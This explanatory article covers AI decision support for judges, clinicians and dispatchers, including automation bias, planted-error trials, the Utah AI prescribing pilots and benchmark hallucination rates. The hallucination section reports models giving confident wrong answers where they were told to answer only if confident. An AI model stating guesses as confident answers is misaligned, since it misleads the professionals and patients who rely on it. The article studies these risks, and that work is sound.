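# Risks from AI outputs that inform but do not replace professional decisions

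## What does it mean for AI to inform a decision without making it?

Decision support is software whose output goes to a person who then makes the decision. Judges, clinicians, emergency dispatchers and police officers use it for choices with legal or medical consequences. The software ranges from short scoring formulas to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Because a person decides what to do with the output, the main danger is that a wrong output misleads that person. How serious this danger is depends partly on how much of the decision the software has settled before anyone sees the output, which varies more than the word "support" suggests.

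### A judge, a doctor and a dispatcher

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a first hearing to decide whether the arrestee can go free until the case ends, and on what terms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the judge received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment in some of these cases. The assessment is a risk assessment instrument that estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime. Court staff calculate them from nine factors, chiefly past convictions and past failures to appear. The printout also gives a recommendation, which a separate set of rules produces by combining the scores with other considerations.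 The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes hears from the defence lawyer about the arrestee's home, work and family.

An emergency doctor may get a looser form of advice, a list of diagnoses to consider that leaves open which one is right. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* describes a test of Isabel, a program that takes a patient's age, gender, travel history and symptoms and returns a list of possible diagnoses, with the life-threatening ones flagged. A research associate typed in the triage nurse's note and gave the physician the list on a tablet before the physician saw the patient. A Swiss trial used such a program later in the process. Under its protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the treating doctor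 was to consult the program at least once while working up the case. According to the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, the trial covered 1,204 patients in four emergency departments.

Dispatchers have the least time. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls as they happen and recalculates, every second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. When the probability passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore it, but one who heeds it has instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The alert comes with no explanation, a feature that *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*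 singles out.

### The range of roles

These outputs leave different amounts of work to the person who receives them. The table orders the possible roles from lightest to heaviest.

| Role of the output | Example | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw information | A defendant's past convictions | Work out what the facts mean and what to do |
| Transcript or summary | The text of an emergency call | The same, and notice anything missing or garbled |
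| Prediction | A score of 5 out of 6 for failing to appear | Decide how much risk is acceptable, and weigh it against other aims |
| Recommendation | "Cash bond" | Accept, change or refuse a named action |
| Draft decision | A prescription ready for approval | Sign, edit or discard it |
| Decision that takes effect unless someone objects | A prescription that goes out at noon unless a doctor stops it | Spot the problem and step in before the deadline |

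The biggest difference in kind is between a prediction and a recommendation. A prediction estimates a fact or a probability, while a recommendation proposes an action, which a probability alone can't determine. A judge who learns that an arrestee has a one-in-three chance of missing court still has to decide whether that risk justifies demanding money for release. Any rule that turns the score into "cash bond" depends on a judgment about how bad missed hearings and new crimes are. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations in Dane County might be unnecessarily severe unless a community considers those outcomes bad enough. A judge who follows such a recommendation adopts somebody else's weighing of the harms, perhaps without noticing.

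The Copenhagen alert works much more like a recommendation, though it looks like a prediction. Whoever set the threshold chose how many needless ambulances to accept for each cardiac arrest caught, and the protocol sets a fixed response to the alert. The system also combines several of the table's roles. It transcribes the call, classifies the text, and then compares the result with the threshold, but the dispatcher sees only the last step. A transcription error can therefore lead to a mistaken alert or to no alert at all.

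### Terms for reliance and error

*Automation bias* means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Following a tool that is nearly always right is therefore not necessarily a bias, and ignoring a tool does not prove good judgement. In the Copenhagen trial, more than four in five of the alerts that dispatchers could see were false, but acting on a doubtful alert may still be sensible when a wasted ambulance trip does far less harm than a missed cardiac arrest.

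A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output. A judge makes one by requiring cash bail because of a high score that mistakenly counts someone else's conviction. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The Copenhagen software detected 85% of confirmed cardiac arrests, so a dispatcher who took the lack of an alert to mean there was no arrest would risk missing some of the remaining 15%. Omission errors are harder to see afterwards because there is no bad advice on record.

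An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The word carries no praise or blame: some overrides rescue a case and others spoil a good recommendation. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, and a little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Take a yes-or-no decision where the software is right in a share *p* of cases. The person accepts a share *a* of the right outputs and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones. The person's final accuracy is then

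*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If the software is right in a share *p* of cases, a reviewer who accepts every output is also right in a share *p*. Human review improves on the software only if the errors caught, (1 − *p*)*r*, outnumber the good outputs rejected, *p*(1 − *a*), where *r* is the share of bad outputs the reviewer catches and *a* is the share of good outputs they accept. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its good outputs. The reviewer then has to catch more than 45% of the bad outputs to improve on the software. If the software is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would lower overall accuracy even if they caught every error. This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious, and a reviewer who reliably catches the few dangerous ones may be worth having even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

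### When the person nearly always agrees

Suppose a doctor approves 97 of every 100 prescriptions that an AI drafts. The doctor may have examined each case, reached a view and found that the draft matched it, or may have glanced at the drafts and signed. The approval rate is the same either way, but if the doctor only glanced, the AI in effect made the decision. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the doctor would have done without the draft, or with a wrong one.

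Experiments can supply that comparison. In Dane County the judge received the printout only in cases whose number ended in an even digit, and in Copenhagen the software suppressed its alerts for a randomly chosen half of eligible calls. Everyday practice has no such control group, so institutions often rely on agreement rates, which are easy to misread. If most patients need the same standard treatment, a crude program that always proposed it would agree with doctors most of the time. Doctors also disagree among themselves, which limits how much agreement anyone should expect. Early figures from another Utah pilot, for repeat prescriptions, take this disagreement into account. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a better benchmark than a bare percentage, but it doesn't measure how far the AI's answer influenced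 the reviewers' own.

The professional's view can also influence the AI's output, and the AI's agreement is then weak confirmation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had doctors and a language model diagnose the same written cases. In a sample of 58, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor's answer was entered first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

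A high rate of agreement with an AI tool does not prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer of an excellent tool will also agree nearly always. The informative measure is how often the person rejects wrong outputs, which can be calculated only if someone independently establishes which outputs were wrong. Legal tests for when advice counts as decisive run into the same difficulty.

### Which tool, and whose hands

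People often confuse two further distinctions, one between types of software and the other between types of reader. A specialised tool serves one task, such as detecting cardiac arrest, while a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a public chatbot, is an AI model built for many tasks. The reader may be a professional in the matter at hand or a layperson, someone without professional training in it, so a surgeon asking about a tenancy dispute is a layperson.

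Both professionals and laypeople use both specialised and general-purpose tools, so all four combinations occur. The Copenhagen dispatchers are professionals with a specialised tool. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who used a specialised diagnostic system to find the right care. Everett and colleagues gave doctors a general-purpose model, GPT-4, and turned it into a diagnostic aid through written instructions, without retraining it. The remaining combination is a member of the public asking a chatbot about a rash or a court summons.

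A specialised tool has a known task, so someone can measure its error rate on that task before anyone relies on it. With a general-purpose model, the task depends on the user's question, and a few paragraphs of instructions can change what the product is for. Professional training gives readers knowledge to check an answer against, but does not guarantee that they will check.

### The Utah acne pilot

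A programme in Utah is set to move one system within a year from drafting prescriptions for a doctor's approval to issuing them itself. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that treats mild to moderate acne through an app, as KSL reported in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026). The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a first prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The software can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that it does not handle severe acne or offer oral drugs.

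*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards in a second stage of up to 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. Other accounts differ on the timing. For the second stage, ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews, while the company's description, quoted by ABC News, promises a review of every case "at least weekly". For the last stage, the company describes a monthly 10% sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

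For the first hundred patients, the AI only drafts a decision, and nothing reaches the patient unless a physician acts. After that, the decision is automated: the prescription goes out based on the software's output, and a physician may not see it until days later. This goes further than the last row of the table because the decision takes effect before any doctor can object. Late review can still stop a cream that irritates the skin and show whether the system is starting to make more errors, but it can't prevent a patient from receiving the wrong prescription. The only person who makes a decision before treatment starts is the patient, a layperson who can choose whether to use the cream. In the last stage of the company's plan, about nine in ten routine prescriptions would get no physician review at all.

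ABC News reports that loosening oversight requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Before the pilot, Nolla Health had reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the agreement target is slightly below the company's starting figure. An absence of serious adverse events among 100 patients would also be weak evidence of safety, because by the usual statistical rule of thumb it is compatible with a true rate of serious harm as high as about 3 in 100. The restriction to a narrow set of mild treatments is probably a better reason to expect few serious injuries than any result the first stage could produce.

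The repeat-prescription pilot run by the company Doctronic has already led to a dispute over the same shift. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend it. Officials refused because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That was a fair defence of the pilot at the time, but it does not apply to the later phases, in which review comes after the prescription and eventually covers only a random sample. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

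Paperwork may not show when an AI has gone from informing a decision to making it. A pharmacy specialist told Drug Topics (2026) that in the later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will make the decision independently, while a company physician's name stays on the prescription. A pharmacist reading the label could not tell whether that physician had approved the refill or had never seen it.

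## How can an AI output mislead someone who is free to reject it?

A doctor can refuse to sign a prescription that an AI drafted, and a judge can reject an AI's recommendation of cash bond. But they can stop an error this way only if they suspect one. An AI output can prevent that suspicion by changing how a person searches for and weighs evidence, or which facts reach them. Psychologists found most of the effects on judgement long before chatbots existed, often in flight simulators, and they affect both experts and novices.

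### Anchoring and selective adherence

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to give one close to it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect, known as anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

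Unlike the wheel, an AI output usually carries some information, so adjusting a judgment towards it is often sensible. The harm comes from adjusting too far, or from letting the first answer narrow what the professional looks for next. A doctor who reads "migraine" before meeting a patient may ask about nausea and sensitivity to light but not about how suddenly the pain began, and a sudden onset could point to bleeding in the brain.

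Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how strongly a risk score pulls on people's estimates. They showed 554 online workers in the United States profiles of real defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. For a given defendant, let *c* be the average estimate of people who did not see the score, *t* the average of those who did, and *r* the score itself. The score's influence is then

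(*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and an influence of 1 means that they adopted it. If people estimate a 30% risk on average without the score, the score is 50%, and they estimate 40% on average with it, the influence is 0.5. When the score suggested a higher risk, its influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants than for white defendants.

Selective adherence means accepting advice more readily when it fits an existing belief. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert, which counts against the idea that people defer to machines in particular. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched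 a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials wary.

The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, but where it occurs, it is hard to detect from records. An official who rejects a third of a system's outputs looks independent. But if the official rejected only the outputs that contradicted their prejudices, they accepted every error that agreed with those prejudices.

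### Fewer checks, and silence taken for safety

Checking a tool that is usually right seldom reveals an error. Suppose each check takes five minutes and never misses an error. If the tool errs in one case in ten, a reviewer spends an average of 50 minutes for each error found. If it errs in one case in a hundred, the reviewer spends more than eight hours. It is reasonable to check less often when errors are that rare, especially when other patients are waiting, but the reviewer is then less likely to catch the errors that do occur.

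Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Experts are also prone to this, and practice alone does not correct it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both omission and commission errors. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction for 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

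Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, so blind faith in it does not explain these results. On average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, therefore treats automation bias as a mental shortcut in which the aid replaces a person's own vigilant search. The students' joystick task was very different from the work of doctors or judges,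 so the exact rates mean little outside the laboratory. The comparison is still good evidence that an aid can create errors, because students without it had almost no trouble with the same events.

The absence of an alert is often ambiguous. A pharmacist who sees no interaction warning may conclude that two drugs are safe together, but the software also shows no warning if the patient's record lacks one of the drugs. A missing output can also count against someone. In Virginia, officers interview arrestees in jail to calculate a risk score. Riley (2024) reports in *Overriding (In)justice* that judges may take a missing score as a sign that the arrestee refused to cooperate. Yet officers in one area suspected jail staff of falsely reporting refusals to avoid arranging interviews.

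### The decision that is easier to defend

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what anyone believes about the case. Suppose a judge thinks an arrestee poses little danger and releases him, and he then commits a violent crime. The judge can point to the risk-assessment tool's recommendation if it favored release, but will look reckless if it favored detention. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess modeled this idea formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their model, the recommendation serves as a default and departing from it carries a penalty, so the decision-maker follows it more often than its information warrants. Telling the judge the tool's true error rate would not remove this effect, because the effect does not come from a mistaken belief about the tool.

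Ordinary procedure can make disagreeing with an AI output more work than accepting it. Riley describes how a pretrial officer in Virginia who formally overrides the instrument's recommendation must justify the decision to the court in writing. This usefully leaves a record for others to examine, but it also makes agreeing quicker. People can also feel less responsible for an outcome because the automation seems to be in charge, an effect called a "moral buffer" in earlier work that Green and Chen cite.

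### Facts that never reach the reader

In Skitka's experiment, participants who doubted the aid could look at the gauges. A professional who works from a summary or a transcript may have nothing in view to check it against. If a summary of a patient's notes leaves out a blood thinner, nothing on the page looks wrong, so the surgeon has little reason to open the original notes.

Language models often leave out qualifications when they summarize. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models on scientific texts and found that the odds of an overbroad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. A doctor reading such a summary might learn that a drug works without learning that the trial enrolled only young adults. Newer models do not always omit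 fewer facts. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software and more often omitted key facts.

A risk score condenses a person's history much further than a summary does, and it depends on choices that the judge never sees. Virginia's instrument gives credit for employment, which officers learn to define as 20 hours of work a week or caring for a relative. One officer told Riley that he counted work whether or not the person paid tax on it, because he thought the point was a structured use of time. Another officer could reasonably decide otherwise. Many of the pretrial workers Riley interviewed acknowledged changing the instrument's inputs or outputs, sometimes without leaving a digital trace, though interviews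 cannot establish how often this happens. A judge who trusts the score because every defendant went through the same calculation is therefore assuming that the process is more uniform than it is.

Fluent prose can mislead even when it leaves nothing out. An unsure colleague usually hesitates or hedges, and listeners use those cues. A language model may state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

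### Rejecting good advice

People who have learned to distrust a tool can make the opposite mistake of rejecting its good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Every forecasting tool makes some mistakes, so regular users of a good one will see enough of them to be put off.

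Green and Chen's participants predicted less accurately than the risk score they were shown, although the score was only moderately accurate. Their bonus depended on accuracy, so on average they would have earned more by copying the score. Those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. But these were laypeople predicting a single outcome. Judges in Kentucky, who rejected many recommendations for release, may have considered aims or facts that the score left out.

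### When advice helps on balance

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right. Let *a* be the person's chance of ending up right when the AI is right, and *b* the person's chance of ending up right when the AI is wrong. The person's accuracy with the AI is

*T* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*

Anchoring and skipped checks lower *b*, while algorithm aversion lowers *a*. When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong output does not guarantee a right decision. A doctor may reject the AI's wrong diagnosis but choose another wrong one, which also lowers *b*.

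Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, and that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.50. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, *T* is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905, a clear improvement. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, *T* is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77, which is worse than no AI at all. The break-even point is the value of *q* that makes *T* equal to 0.80:

*q* = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 0.667

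An AI that is right 70% of the time would therefore help this person slightly, even though it is less accurate than the person working alone, because the person accepts most of its correct outputs and still gets the right answer in half the cases where the AI is wrong.

Skitka's experiment gives real values for the formula. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figures for the 12 events on which the aid failed follow from the others by subtraction.

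| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Here *a* is about 0.94 and *b* is 0.47. The aid raised the overall score by five events, but when it failed, the students mishandled more than half of the events they would otherwise have handled correctly. If the success rates in the first two rows stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 80% of the time. But the rates would probably shift, since people who saw more failures might check more often.

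An average gain can also hide a loss for a particular group. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and a diagnostic AI that is right for 95% of the 800 who resemble its training data and for 60% of the other 200. The doctors have the same accuracy as the person in the worked example. Without the AI, they get 640 of the larger group and 160 of the smaller group right. With it, they get 742 of the larger group and 154 of the smaller group right. A hospital that tracked only total accuracy would see it rise from 80% to almost 90% and miss that six more patients in the smaller group received a wrong diagnosis.

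A tool with identical error rates for Black and white defendants could still lead to unequal decisions, because *a* and *b* can also differ between groups. Green and Chen's participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black.

### How often current models guess

An output of "I don't know" does less damage than a wrong answer, because the person can fall back on unaided judgement. In the worked example, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know" would raise the chance of a right decision in those cases from 0.50 to 0.80. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined.

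The table combines the firm's November report on OpenAI's models with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October | 50% |
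| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 59% |

The rates can rise or fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on an older version of the test had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the next Astra model guessed more often.

A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it does not get right, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). Fable therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon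 answers only 58% correctly but fewer than 5% wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in eight of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. But Fable also answers many questions that Carbon does not, so a low hallucination rate alone does not make a model the better adviser.

The test is also very different from professional use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including health and law, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no search tool or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident. A clinician's software may have access to the patient's record and current guidelines, and a hurried user may not ask for caution. The questions do not test whether a summary of a patient's notes is complete. No professional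 reads the answers, so the test cannot provide a value for *b*. Two models with the same hallucination rate could mislead doctors to very different degrees if one model's wrong answers were easy to recognise and the other's were plausible.

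## What happens when clinicians receive wrong advice?

To measure how far wrong advice misleads doctors, researchers have to give some doctors wrong advice on purpose, which they can't do when real patients depend on the result. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from written cases and archived scans. Studies in working clinics test whether care improves when clinicians have a tool that is mostly right. The two kinds of study suggest very different levels of danger, partly because wrong advice is much more common in the studies that use written cases and archived scans.

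### Planted errors in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output. A randomly chosen half received unaltered recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians could also use conventional reference sources, and none had to look at the AI's advice.

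Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These figures come from the preprint of a paper that NEJM AI published in 2026.

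The score measures reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. A physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis could lose points on every part of the score.

The averages probably understate the effect of each error because they include three cases where the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 23 points before adjustment. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled the rest.

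The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. All the physicians in it were trained, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it shows that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but not whether training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to make trained physicians more careful.

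### Is the machine the problem?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague will probably also do worse than one who hears the right diagnosis. To test whether the source mattered, the trial would have needed another control group that received the same errors from a source other than AI. If the errors did more harm when attributed to AI, something about automation would be to blame, but if the harm was equal, the doctors would have a more general weakness.

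In an earlier experiment that made almost this comparison, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found no special deference to algorithms in their Dutch experiments. The reply is therefore probably right about the mechanism, although Gaube's study dates from 2021, before doctors had chatbots that could argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis.

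Automation bias requires only that people trust an output more than they should, not that they trust machines more than colleagues. The Pakistani trial leaves some doubt about whether its physicians trusted GPT-4o too much. Physicians who expected it to be right nine times in ten had good reason to rely on it, and they did not know in advance that half of the recommendations they received contained an error.

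How to prevent errors from wrong advice depends on why clinicians follow it. If they trust any confident adviser, teaching them to be suspicious of computers would not help much. Wrong advice from an AI model can also affect more patients than a colleague's mistake, since every clinic that uses the model may receive the same bad advice.

### False alarms and missed findings on scans

Radiologists took part in similar experiments before language models were common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining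 40 wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller, more recent test. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were on harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how both studies' results varied with the readers' experience.

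| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it seemed to protect readers completely only in the brain scan study. Each figure in that study rests on 30 readings, so a modest effect on the most experienced readers could easily have gone unnoticed. The mammography result is more striking, since even specialists with long experience rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But their ratings had no consequences for anyone, and Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong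 far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error, but these readers were professionals doing a task from their own job.

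AI advice can change how confident clinicians are without changing the diagnosis they record. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI over their first impression. A resident who becomes surer of a wrong rating is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

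### Explanations did not rescue the readers

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians why a model reached its answer helps them notice when its reasons are bad. They asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

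Unlike the Pakistani trial, this study measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, though the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. Without explanations, the biased model's harm was about four times the standard model's benefit, so AI would reduce accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of predictions came from biased models.

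Later work gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with and without AI. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

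A written explanation may even increase deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, and that explanations from language models had a particularly strong effect when shown first. Anchoring would produce this pattern. Checking a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning can also take as much work as making the diagnosis, whereas a heat map shows the doctor where on the scan to look.

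### Fewer recorded errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. Unlike the Pakistani physicians, Penda's clinicians therefore usually write down a decision before they see the AI's feedback on it.

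*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results for the main study period. The last column is calculated from the study's estimates of how many visits it takes to prevent one error.

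| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error avoided, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 8.8 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 7.2 |

These are large benefits for a tool that many clinicians at first ignored. During the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as colleagues for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then coached the clinicians with access and showed them how they compared with their peers. Their share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Their visits also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

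OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes because it prompted them for missing details. Some of the apparent improvement in history-taking could therefore reflect better record-keeping.

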